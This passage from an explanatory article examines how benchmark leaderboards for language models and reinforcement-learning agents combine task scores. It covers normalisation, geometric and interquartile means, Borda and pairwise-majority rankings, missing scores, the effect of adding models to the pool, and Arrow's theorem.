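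Pinchuk points out that this method, unlike ranking, keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within each column, but that the scores depend on the range of results observed. In a competition to predict which bank customers will leave, the top score at 1,200 seconds was 0.928, several models were in the 0.92s, and one scored 0.813. If 0.813 was the lowest score, a model with 0.924 would get a normalised score of 0.97. If the weak model left the pool and the next lowest score was 0.920, the same 0.924 would get 0.50, and the same difference in raw score on that task would count about 14 times as much.

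Min–max rescaling makes a cardinal rule depend on which models are compared, which was one of the faults that led HELM to drop mean win rate. It also magnifies tiny gaps, as it did with HELM's scores for summaries. In one of Pinchuk's competitions, many models' errors at 1,200 seconds were within a few ten-thousandths of the best, 0.0562. Rescaling would turn those gaps into large differences unless some model did much worse.

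His main leaderboard takes each model's best normalised score across the three time limits, then averages these scores over the competitions. In the bank competition, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with 0.9267, and GPT OSS 120B led at 1,200 seconds with 0.9280. Both get a normalised score of 1.0 because each was best within its time limit.

Normalising by fixed limits avoids these problems when designers can work out what the limits are. On Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, researchers used to divide each score by that of PPO, a standard training algorithm. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this let a small fraction of the games dominate the mean. They recommended using each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead, because these do not change when a new agent is added.

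### Ratios and the geometric mean

Dividing by a reference model's score is normalisation with a lower reference of 0. Computer engineers did this with speed tests long before anyone ranked language models, and usually took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) showed that averaging the ratios this way leads to mistaken conclusions.

Suppose model A scores 2 and 8 on two tasks, model B scores 4 and 4, and higher is better.

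| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A divided by A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B divided by A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B divided by B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B is 25% better when A is the reference, and A is 25% better when B is the reference. The results contradict each other because changing the reference changes the task weights. Dividing by A's scores gives the tasks weights of 1/2 and 1/8, so the task that B wins counts four times as much as the other. Dividing by B's scores weights them equally. Since the arithmetic mean of ratios is never smaller than their geometric mean, the method tends to favour the model that isn't the reference.

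Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for averaging normalised results. Here it ties the two models whichever one is the reference. The reason is that the reference scores can be separated out. For n tasks with scores s₁ to sₙ and reference scores r₁ to rₙ, the geometric mean of the ratios is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The denominator is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper on predicting when events will happen, relies on this property when it ranks methods on twelve datasets by the geometric mean of their scores relative to a reference method. It includes the same proof.

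Multiplying all the scores on a task by a positive constant doesn't change a ranking by geometric mean, but subtracting a chance baseline can. Suppose model X scores 50 on a four-option test and 70 on another task, while model Z scores 55 and 63. The product of the two scores, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, is 3,500 for X and 3,465 for Z, so X leads. If the designer first subtracts the 25 points that guessing would earn on the four-option test, the products become 1,750 and 1,890, and Z leads.

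A single score of 0 also makes the geometric mean 0, however good the other results are, and negative scores, which Reflection's unclipped formula can produce, may leave it without a meaningful value. A common fix is to add a small constant to every score, but the size of the constant can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 0.5 on all ten. The first model wins by 0.58 to 0.51 if the constant is 0.01, but loses by 0.46 to 0.50 if it is 0.001.

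The extra weight on low scores, which lifted Palmyra to second place on HELM's table, can also reward luck. On a test with 100 questions, a model that goes from 2% to 4% doubles its score by answering two more questions correctly. If a suite includes very hard tasks, on which most models score near zero, those few answers would determine much of its ranking.

Other writers on computer performance objected that the geometric mean does not correspond to anything a user experiences. Suppose the scores in the table were running times in seconds. A would need 10 seconds to finish both tasks and B would need 8, so a user who runs each task once should choose B, even though the two have equal geometric means. These critics preferred arithmetic means weighted by how often people run each program. The advantage of the geometric mean is that the ranking doesn't depend on the reference, but that ranking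 is not necessarily the one a given user needs.

Some developers divide the finished average instead of the separate task scores. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) divides its Italian-English model's average benchmark score by the number of tokens in its training data, and separately by the number of parameters it uses at a time. The model beat larger models on both measures. Dividing by training data almost guarantees that result. EngGPT2 trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so Qwen3 would earn 2.8 points per trillion tokens even with a perfect score of 100, and EngGPT2 would beat that with any average above 7. The figure may interest someone who has to pay for training, but it is a poor guide to which model gives better answers.

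### Outliers, the median and the interquartile mean

Human-normalised Atari scores have no upper limit, so one game can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues found that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50, or more than 50 times the human level, on the game James Bond. In a mean over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9, almost as much as an agent would gain by rising from random play to human level on all 55.

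Researchers therefore often reported the median instead. Outliers don't affect it, but an agent could also score 0 on nearly half the games without changing it. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that researchers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games where its scores are near the middle.

The median is also noisy, because an agent's score varies from one training run to the next and researchers typically did only three to five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. They concluded that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs. For one agent, SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, while SPR's advantage over a rival was 0.08.

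They recommended the interquartile mean instead, which pools all the runs on all the games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 2 and 50, the mean is 6.8, the median is 0.55 and the interquartile mean is 0.575. If the 0.1 and the 0.3 both fall to 0, the median stays at 0.55 while the interquartile mean drops to 0.5. The interquartile mean also stabilises with far fewer runs. For SPR, its expected value changed by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100, compared with 0.05 for the median.

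The choice among the three can change the agents' ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, which introduces the method RL-D², reports all three for seven agents on 56 Atari games, with three runs per game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-D² | 31.33 | 4.09 | 4.98 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
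| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| DQN-Macro | 7.54 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| R2D2 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |

PPO is last by the mean and fifth by the other two measures. DQN's mean is more than twice PPO's, but their interquartile means are practically equal, so DQN's higher mean must come from a few very high scores.

IMPALA-Macro has a higher mean score than IMPALA, but IMPALA has a higher interquartile mean. The 95% confidence intervals are well apart on both measures, so further runs would probably confirm both results. IMPALA-Macro has higher peak scores, which raise its mean, while IMPALA does better on its mid-scoring games, which count for more in the interquartile mean.

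Like the median, the interquartile mean is a cardinal rule that depends on the reference scores used for normalisation. These references affect which scores fall in the middle half and how much those scores count. The interquartile mean also discards the top and bottom quarters of each agent's runs, so two agents' averages can be based on different games.

Another way to deal with outliers is to cap each score at 1, so that an agent gets no extra credit for playing better than people. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a related measure, the optimality gap, which is how far an agent falls short of 1 on average. On the full Atari benchmark, it ranked the agents differently than the median and the interquartile mean did. Newer agents had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level.

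The interquartile mean is still used for Atari. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, chose it because agents master Breakout, Boxing and Krull so easily that those games would inflate the mean. Their new agent scored 0.96 against 0.84 for its predecessor, BBF, and beat it on 15 of the 26 games. The interquartile mean is less necessary for language-model suites because most of their metrics stop at 100%, so no single task can produce a score 50 times the reference unless the reference is very small.

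### Published weights in a current index

A designer can also state the weights openly, as Artificial Analysis does in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current in November 2026. The index has four equally weighted categories, but the evaluations within them have different weights. The last column shows how much a model must improve on each evaluation to gain a point on the index.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Gain worth one index point |
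|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 20 points |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 20 points |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 6.7 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 10 points |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 6.7 points |
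| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 10 points |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 10 points |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 20 points |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 10% | 10 points |

Only AA-Briefcase needs a reference range, because its result is an Elo rating, which has no natural limits. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it gets 0.25. The width of 2,000 matters as much as the published 15% weight, because halving it to 1,000 would make each Elo point count double while the table still showed 15%. The firm keeps the range fixed so that a model's contribution stays stable, which avoids the problem with min–max rescaling, but it reserves the right to change the range as models improve.

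Weights on evaluations also imply weights on individual questions. The CritPt subset has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, and each evaluation counts for 10%. One CritPt physics problem therefore counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

The weights change often. The category for office and agent work, which was called Agents until October, counted for 25% of the index in January 2026, 34% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October. Reweighting alone can change a model's total. The four category scores that give Mistral Large 4 a total of about 26.0 under the current equal weights would give it 27.2 under the June weights. This calculation ignores that the categories also contained different tests in June. Raschka therefore keeps scores from different versions of the index apart in his model gallery.

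Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives each profession its own weights, based on how often a skill comes up in that field's work. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the general index but 30% of the finance and accounting index, where business knowledge counts for another 25%. A model can therefore lead one profession's index and trail on another's with the same test results.

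## Ranking by wins and places instead of scores

Any average of scores, normalised or not, sets how much a point on one task is worth in points on another. Ordinal rules avoid this by using only the order of the models on each task. But there are several ways to combine these orders into one ranking, and the results can differ from each other and from the ranking by mean score.

### Four rules on one small matrix

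In this invented score matrix, four models have taken five tests, and the scores are percentages of right answers.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 82 | 52 | 66 | 70 | 68.8 |
| B | 73 | 81 | 51 | 68 | 77 | 70.0 |
| C | 71 | 79 | 85 | 65 | 75 | 75.0 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 72 | 59.4 |

Model C has the highest mean score by five points because it is 33 points ahead of the next model on Task 3. It comes third on Tasks 1, 2 and 4.

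The **Borda count**, which dates from the eighteenth century, gives each model points for its place on each task and ranks the models by their total points. With n models, first place earns n − 1 points, second place earns n − 2, and last place earns nothing.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
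| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model's **mean win rate** is the share of other models it beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. B beats two of the three other models on Tasks 1 and 2, one on Task 3, and all three on Tasks 4 and 5. Its mean win rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.73. A has 0.67, C has 0.53 and D has 0.07.

**Pairwise majority** compares the models two at a time and ranks A above B if A does better on more tasks than B does. A beats B on Tasks 1, 2 and 3, beats C on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, and beats D on every task except the fifth. Voting theorists call a model like A, which beats every rival, a Condorcet winner. B beats C by four tasks to one, and B and C both beat D on all five, so the full ranking is A, B, C, D. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and the rule then produces no ranking.

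The **Kemeny consensus** is the ranking of models that differs least from the rankings on the individual tasks. The difference is the number of pairs of models that the consensus and a task's ranking put in opposite orders, added up over all the tasks.

The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts two tasks on A against B, two on A against C, one on A against D and one on B against C, for a total of 6. Borda's order, B, A, C, D, has a total of 7 because it contradicts three tasks on A against B instead of two. The order by mean score, C, B, A, D, has a total of 11. No ranking can have a total below 6, because every ranking must contradict at least the smaller side on each pair, and the smaller sides here add up to 6. The Kemeny consensus is the majority ranking unless the majorities form a cycle. In that case it still gives a ranking, although several may tie for the lowest total.

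| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | C, B, A, D |
| Borda count | B, A, C, D |
| Mean win rate | B, A, C, D |
| Pairwise majority | A, B, C, D |
| Kemeny consensus | A, B, C, D |

Borda and pairwise majority rank A and B differently because of Task 5, where B is first and A is last. Pairwise majority counts this as one loss for A, while Borda puts A three points behind B on that task because it finished three places lower.

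Kemeny's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, but the eleven on HELM's long-context table can be ranked in almost 40 million. Rofin and colleagues left Kemeny out of their set of voting rules because finding its winner is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of models grows. They note that people often use the Borda count as an approximation, but on this matrix Borda would put a different model first than Kemeny does.

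### Why Borda and mean win rate agree, and how ties separate them

If no two models tie on a task, the model in place r beats the n − r models below it. Borda gives it n − r points, and its win rate on that task is (n − r) / (n − 1). Over m tasks, therefore:

mean win rate = Borda total / (m × (n − 1))

In the example, the divisor is 5 × 3 = 15, so B's 11 points become 0.73. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the order of the models. Average rank also gives this order, because a model's Borda total is m × n minus the sum of its places. B's places add up to 9, so its total is 20 − 9 = 11.

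Ties can break this agreement. The win rate that Liang and colleagues used for HELM Lite gives neither of two tied models any credit, while other conventions give each of them half a point or a full point. B would tie with C on both tasks if it had scored 71 on Task 1 and 79 on Task 2.

| Credit for a tie | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Half a point each | 10 | 10 | 9 | A and B |
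| A full point each | 10 | 11 | 10 | B |

The half-point convention gives the same order as the average rank. The full-point convention matches sports tables, where two competitors can both come second and the next comes fourth.

Ties are most common on short tests with right-or-wrong answers, because a 100-question test has only 101 possible scores. All seven tied pairs in HELM's long-context table are on its three question-answering tasks. The summaries and MRCR columns, which use finer-grained scores, have none. Designers who build a suite from many short tests should therefore publish their rule for handling ties along with the ranking.

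### The case for ignoring the size of a lead

The main argument for ordinal rules, and the reason HELM Lite used one, is that they don't require benchmarks to share a unit. A model that scores higher than another on BLEU gets a win, whatever scale BLEU uses.

Ordinal rules also limit the effect of one unusual score. If C had scored 53 on Task 3 instead of 85, it would still have come first there, and none of the ordinal rankings would have changed. But its mean would have fallen from 75.0 to 68.6, dropping it from first place to third, behind B and A.

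A model can score unusually low for reasons that have little to do with ability. Liang and colleagues marked answers strictly on format, so a chatty model could lose marks for a correct answer. They considered this fair, since a program that reads the output needs the right format. Under the mean, the penalty for a format failure grows with the number of points lost, while under mean win rate the model can do no worse than last place on that task. Mean win rate still penalizes such failures, though. GPT-4 Turbo finished behind the older GPT-4 on HELM Lite, which Liang and colleagues attributed to its weaker instruction-following.

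Counting places favors models that do well across tasks. GPT-4 topped HELM Lite even though five other models were each best on at least one task. Yi was best on questions about stories, GPT-4 Turbo on medical exams and Palmyra on translation, while Llama 2 and a version of PaLM 2 each led on one of two forms of the same search-question task.

Whether a ranking should favor steady models depends on the user. In the invented matrix, someone whose work resembles Task 3 should choose C, but all four ordinal rules rank C third. A 33-point lead is an outlier only if it has little bearing on what the user wants, and that can't be determined from the score matrix.

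### The case against

A win by a tiny margin counts as much as a win by a huge one, even when the tiny margin is probably luck. Suppose one model would answer 71% of all possible questions of some kind correctly and another would answer 70%. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is about two points if their errors are independent. The weaker model would then come out ahead roughly three times in ten and collect the whole win. (Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than this.)

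In the invented matrix, A is the majority winner because it leads B by one point on each of Tasks 1, 2 and 3, although B leads by two points on Task 4 and by seven on Task 5. If each test had 100 questions, one more right answer for B on any of the first three tasks would have tied that task, and two more would have given B the head-to-head win and first place.

A large improvement can also have no effect under an ordinal rule. If D's scores on the first four tasks rose to 70, 78, 50 and 64, its mean would rise by 7.4 points, but D would still be last on all four tasks and its Borda total would still be 1. But A could take first place from B under the Borda count by gaining three points on Task 4.

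As Liang and colleagues conceded, a win rate is also meaningful only within the group of models being compared. B's 0.73 means B won 73% of its comparisons with A, C and D. If stronger models joined the leaderboard, that figure would fall even though B's answers stayed the same, so it can't measure progress from one year to the next.

Counting a win only if the lead is large enough to trust might limit the effect of luck. If the matrix ignores leads of two points or less, C has 8 wins, B has 7, A has 6 and D has none, which is the same order as the mean. But this rule is cardinal, because it depends on the size of the gaps, and it needs a threshold for every task. A two-point threshold can't be applied to a running time in seconds, so the designer again has to deal with tasks measured in different units.

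### HELM's path from win rate to mean score

HELM is the clearest example of a suite that adopted an ordinal rule and later dropped it, partly because small variations in scores could invert ranks. HELM Lite made such variations more likely by running each test with one random selection of worked examples in the prompt, whereas the original HELM used three selections. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that this made individual results vary more, but hoped the totals would stay stable.

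Stanford CRFM explained its switch to averaging scores for HELM Capabilities in March 2025, but HELM Safety, released in November 2024, already ranked models by the mean of their benchmark scores, scaled from 0 to 1. Averaging was easier to defend there than on HELM Lite, because most of the scores came from the same two AI judges rating how harmless the answers were.

The concern about small variations was justified. Stanford CRFM compared its results on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option knowledge test, with figures from the test's own leaderboard and from developers. Of the models compared, these five scored highest in HELM's runs, with their places among the five in brackets.

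| Model | HELM | MMLU-Pro leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.733 (1) | 0.761 (1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.729 (2) | 0.703 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.719 (3) | 0.733 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 0.712 (4) | 0.747 (3) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.688 (5) | 0.759 (2) |

Llama's figure in the last column comes from its developer. The models in second to fifth place appear in opposite order in the two columns, although the test is nominally the same. Among these five models, DeepSeek's win rate on the task is 0 with HELM's figures and 0.75 with the others. In a suite of five tasks, switching between the two sets of figures for this one task would change DeepSeek's mean win rate by 0.15, a large change on a scale from 0 to 1, but its mean score by only 0.014.

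Small score differences can also change a ranking by mean score. DeepSeek was third on HELM Capabilities with a mean of 0.665, and another 0.014 would have tied it with Gemini 2.0 Flash for first. Using the mean makes the totals steadier, but the order of closely matched models remains uncertain.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) still ranks models by mean score on seven Arabic-language benchmarks. Its top model, Arabic.AI's LLM-X, had the highest score on six of the seven, so pairwise majority would also have put it first. The best model with downloadable weights, a version of Qwen3, had a mean of 0.786. Readers can compare that mean with a later model's mean on the same tests, which they could not do with a win rate.

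HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026. Volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available but will not add features, so HELM's ranking rule is unlikely to change again.

### MTEB's choice of the Borda count

Other designers have adopted a rule like the one HELM gave up. Gordienko and colleagues name MTEB as the most notable leaderboard that uses the Borda count, citing a 2025 paper on the benchmark. MTEB tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Except for how it treats ties, the Borda count gives the same ranking as HELM's old rule.

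The makeup of the two suites helps explain the choice. HELM Capabilities has five tasks, and only one needed rescaling. MTEB covers dozens of datasets for different jobs, such as searching, classifying and grouping texts, and the metrics for those jobs are not comparable. Having many tasks also makes the Borda count less sensitive to luck. A lucky place on one task affects a fifth of the evidence when there are five tasks but only a fiftieth when there are fifty, and lucky and unlucky places tend to cancel out.

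MTEB still has the other two weaknesses. A model's Borda total is meaningful only within the current pool of models, and a model that improves without overtaking another gains no points.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked old leaderboards

Rofin and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule changes real leaderboards. They used GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of English-language tasks from 2018 and 2019 whose official rankings use the arithmetic mean. They compared 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE, including a human baseline on each.

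Besides the Borda count, they used several other voting rules:

- **Plurality** counts only first places.
- **Dowdall** gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so places near the top matter most.
- **Copeland** takes the number of rivals that a model beats by pairwise majority and subtracts the number that beat it.
- **Minimax** ranks a model by its heaviest majority defeat, and the lightest is best.

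The Borda count and the mean put nearly the same systems at the top and bottom of the rankings. On GLUE, the two methods had the same systems in their top seven and bottom seven. On SuperGLUE, they shared six of the top seven and all of the bottom seven. Rofin and colleagues also report rank correlations, but the overlaps are more reliable. The reported correlation of 0.24 between Borda and the mean on SuperGLUE is inconsistent with the overlaps, because two rankings of 22 systems with that much overlap can't have a correlation below about 0.27.

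The human baseline moved much further. It ranked fifteenth on GLUE by mean score, but Copeland tied it with two systems for fourth. Plurality and Dowdall ranked it second because people had the best score on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, plurality and Dowdall all ranked humans first, and minimax tied them with the ERNIE system. Researchers had been describing both benchmarks as nearly exhausted because systems had passed the human average, but Rofin and colleagues point out that this conclusion relied on the mean.

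That result needs some care, because the ordinal rules give different answers about whether machines have caught up with people. The rules that reward first places favoured humans most, while the Borda count, which uses every place, gave a ranking close to the mean's at the top of the table. The tests are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger than the systems on those lists.

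Rofin and colleagues explain that plurality and minimax were designed to choose a winner, and neither was much use for ranking a whole table. Plurality left 25 ties on GLUE and minimax left 21, while Borda and Dowdall left none. Most systems do not come first on any task, so plurality gives them all zero. As a result, plurality and minimax each had only one of their bottom seven systems in common with the mean ranking.

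Ordinal rules do away with units, but someone still has to decide how much each task counts, and equal weighting is one such choice. SuperGLUE has no Condorcet winner when all tasks count equally, but T5, a Google model, becomes one when two reading-comprehension tasks each get half the weight. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems would be the Condorcet winner under some set of weights.

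The study can't establish which ranking is right, and its authors say so: there is no correct order to compare the results with.

### Mixing speed, fairness and accuracy

Ordinal rules are most useful when a suite measures different kinds of things. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained seven small language models on GLUE and measured their performance, efficiency and fairness. They measured efficiency by electricity use, running time, processor time and estimated carbon emissions, and fairness with three datasets that test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences.

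DeBERTa had the best average performance, at 82.73, and RoBERTa was second. A plain Borda count over all the measures instead ranked two distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) highest. These models were efficient, and efficiency had the most votes because it had four measures for every task. Those four measures are also closely related, since a model that runs for longer tends to use more electricity and cause more emissions.

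To correct this, Rofin and colleagues gave performance a total weight of 0.4 and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each, however many measures each group contained. The top three became DistilBERT, ALBERT and BERT. The researchers also tried ranking the models within each group and then combining the three rankings, which put ALBERT first, BERT second and DistilBERT third. DeBERTa won neither time because it needed more computing power than the others and was mediocre on fairness.

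Voting doesn't require deciding how many kilowatt-hours a point of accuracy is worth. But the winner changed depending on whether each measure or each group of measures got one vote, and on whether the voting took one step or two. A designer who switches to voting has to justify how the measures are grouped, just as a designer who averages scores has to justify the units.

### Missing scores

Leaderboards often have gaps because a developer didn't run a test or a test was too expensive. Averaging the remaining scores can produce absurd results. Suppose C's Task 3 score is missing from the invented matrix. C's mean over its other four tasks is 72.5 and B's mean over all five is 70.0, so C leads, even though B beats C on all four tasks they share. This happens only because C's mean leaves out Task 3, where B scored lowest.

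Filling the gap with a typical score avoids that problem but adds a result that was never measured. Using 51, the median of the other three scores on Task 3, would give C a mean of 68.2 and third place. Missing scores are also a problem for Borda, because first place among three models earns fewer points than first place among four.

Pairwise majority handles missing scores more naturally because it compares each pair of models only on the tasks both have taken. B therefore beats C by four tasks to none. Copeland and minimax use the same pairwise results, so they can rank models with missing scores.

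Rofin and colleagues tested how well the rankings hold up when scores are missing. They deleted scores at random, recalculated the top seven and compared it with the original, repeating this 100 times for each setting. To compute the mean, they replaced missing scores with medians. Copeland's rankings were the most stable on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, a suite of 11 video-and-language tasks with only seven competitors, Copeland did about as well as the mean, and minimax did worst. The systems on VALUE were so close together that minimax gave them nearly identical scores, so any missing result could reorder them.

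Random deletion is a lenient test, because real gaps are rarely random. On VALUE, pairwise majority makes humans the Condorcet winner, but the human results cover only 6 of the 11 tasks. The result is fair for those six, but people might have done worse on the other five. A developer who publishes only a model's best results would benefit in the same way. A leaderboard that uses pairwise comparisons to cover gaps should therefore show how many tasks each comparison is based on, and set a minimum number before a model can be ranked.

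## How adding a model can reorder the others

A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the pool, so adding a model changes the win rates of all the others. These changes can differ between models, so a new model can reverse the order of two others whose own results haven't changed, even if it is weak and ranks far below both.

### A fourth model that breaks a tie

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, labelled here P, Q and R. They then add a fourth model, S, which leaves the order of P, Q and R unchanged on every task.

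| Tasks | Best to worst, three models | Best to worst, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

If a model earns one win for each model it beats on each task, the totals are:

| Pool | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 10 | 10 | 7 | |
| Four models | 16 | 19 | 9 | 10 |

P and Q tie before S arrives, and Q leads afterwards. (Zhang and Hardt print P's new win rate as 17/36, but counting gives 16/36. Q has 19/36, so the order is the same either way.)

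Adding S breaks the tie between Q and P. Q beats S on tasks 5 to 7 and P doesn't, so Q gains three wins that P doesn't get. On the other six tasks, S finishes below both, so Q and P each gain six wins. In general, adding a model changes the gap between two others only on the tasks where it ranks between them.

S is worse than Q on all nine tasks, so anyone who can use Q has no reason to use S. A different fourth model would have had the opposite effect. If it had been a slightly weaker copy of P that finished just behind P on every task, P would have 19 wins and Q would have 13.

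Adding one model can change the difference between two models' average ranks by at most one place. It can help the lower-ranked of the two only on tasks where that model already beats the other, so a model that beats another on every task can't be overtaken by it this way. The pairs most likely to switch order have similar average ranks and do well on different tasks.

### Flash, Maverick and Flash Lite

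On Stanford CRFM's long-context leaderboard, Llama 4 Maverick is second among the eleven models by average rank and Gemini 2.0 Flash is third. If the pool contains only the top five models by mean score, the two tie.

| Pool | Flash | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Top five and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| All eleven | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same Google family as Flash, causes the whole difference. It scored 0.155 on summaries, between Maverick's 0.161 and Flash's 0.151, which moves Flash down one place on that task. None of the other five models outside the top five scored between Flash and Maverick on any task.

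Flash falls behind Maverick because Flash Lite scored 0.004 higher than Flash on one task, using a metric that may not measure summaries well. Flash beats Flash Lite on the other four tasks. Flash's and Maverick's scores do not change across the three rows of the table.

GPT-4.1's first place is much safer. It leads Maverick by two full places, and Maverick beats it only on MRCR, by 0.001. Each added model could therefore narrow the gap by at most 0.2, and only by scoring between the two on MRCR.

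### Weaker relatives and statistical tests

Researchers often test average ranks to see whether two algorithms differ by more than chance would explain. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that the result for two algorithms can also depend on which others are in the experiment.

In one example, algorithms A and B each win 10 of 20 data sets by 30 points, so a test of that pair alone shows no difference. Three more algorithms are then added, all of which score between A and B on the data sets that B wins, but never on those that A wins. B's average rank becomes 2.5 and A's becomes 4.0, and the test now shows a significant difference between them.

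The same thing happened with real results for seven algorithms on 54 data sets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of a method called naive Bayes alongside each possible pair of the other five algorithms. The test found a significant difference between the two versions in seven of the ten cases. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. One of these, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found a clear difference whichever other algorithms were included.

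They also describe how the choice of models in a pool can favour a new method. Suppose researchers compare their algorithm with an existing rival and include several weaker variants of their own. When the new algorithm wins, the variants land between it and the rival, so it finishes several places ahead. When the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead. With three variants, the rival must win on four of every five data sets to match the new algorithm's average rank. This can happen without bad intent, since researchers often include weaker variants to show which parts of a method matter.

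Rankings based on people's votes between two answers also depend on which models are included. For each model, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) looked for the model family that moved it furthest up or down. Claude models had the strongest effect, causing the largest fall for 12 models and the largest rise for 10. The paper suggests that this is because the strongest Claude model appeared in more comparisons than any other model. Including models from the same family helped here too, as the other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places.

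### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

A better way of counting wins or places can't fully solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt restate Arrow's theorem for benchmarks. No ordinal rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Non-dictatorship.** No single task decides the ranking of every pair of models on which it has a preference.
- **Pareto efficiency.** A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
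- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task.
- **Universality.** The suite has at least three tasks and three models, and the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task orders.

The Borda count, average rank and mean win rate all violate independence. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but violates universality, because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Ranking the models by one fixed task satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

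Independence also rules out two models swapping places because of changes to other models already on the leaderboard. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) entry can be recast with tasks as voters. Four models finish in the order A, B, C, D on one task and B, A, C, D on two others. B leads A by 8 Borda points to 7. Then updates to C and D lift both above B on the first task, though still below A. B drops to 6 points and A stays at 7, so A now leads even though no model was added and A and B gave the same answers as before.

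Zhang and Hardt's proof shows why the conditions conflict. Call a group of tasks decisive if the final ranking puts one model above another whenever every task in the group does. Pareto efficiency makes the full set of tasks decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, G and H, and suppose the tasks give these orders:

| Tasks | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Part G | X, Y, Z |
| Part H | Z, X, Y |
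| All others | Y, Z, X |

G and H both rank X above Y, so the final ranking must too. If the final ranking also puts X above Z, it matches G's order for that pair against every other task. Otherwise, Z is at least level with X and therefore ranks above Y, which matches H's order against every other task. By independence, the final ranking will follow the same part on that pair whenever the tasks divide in the same way. A further step extends this to every pair of models, so that part is decisive on its own. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive task, which is a dictator.

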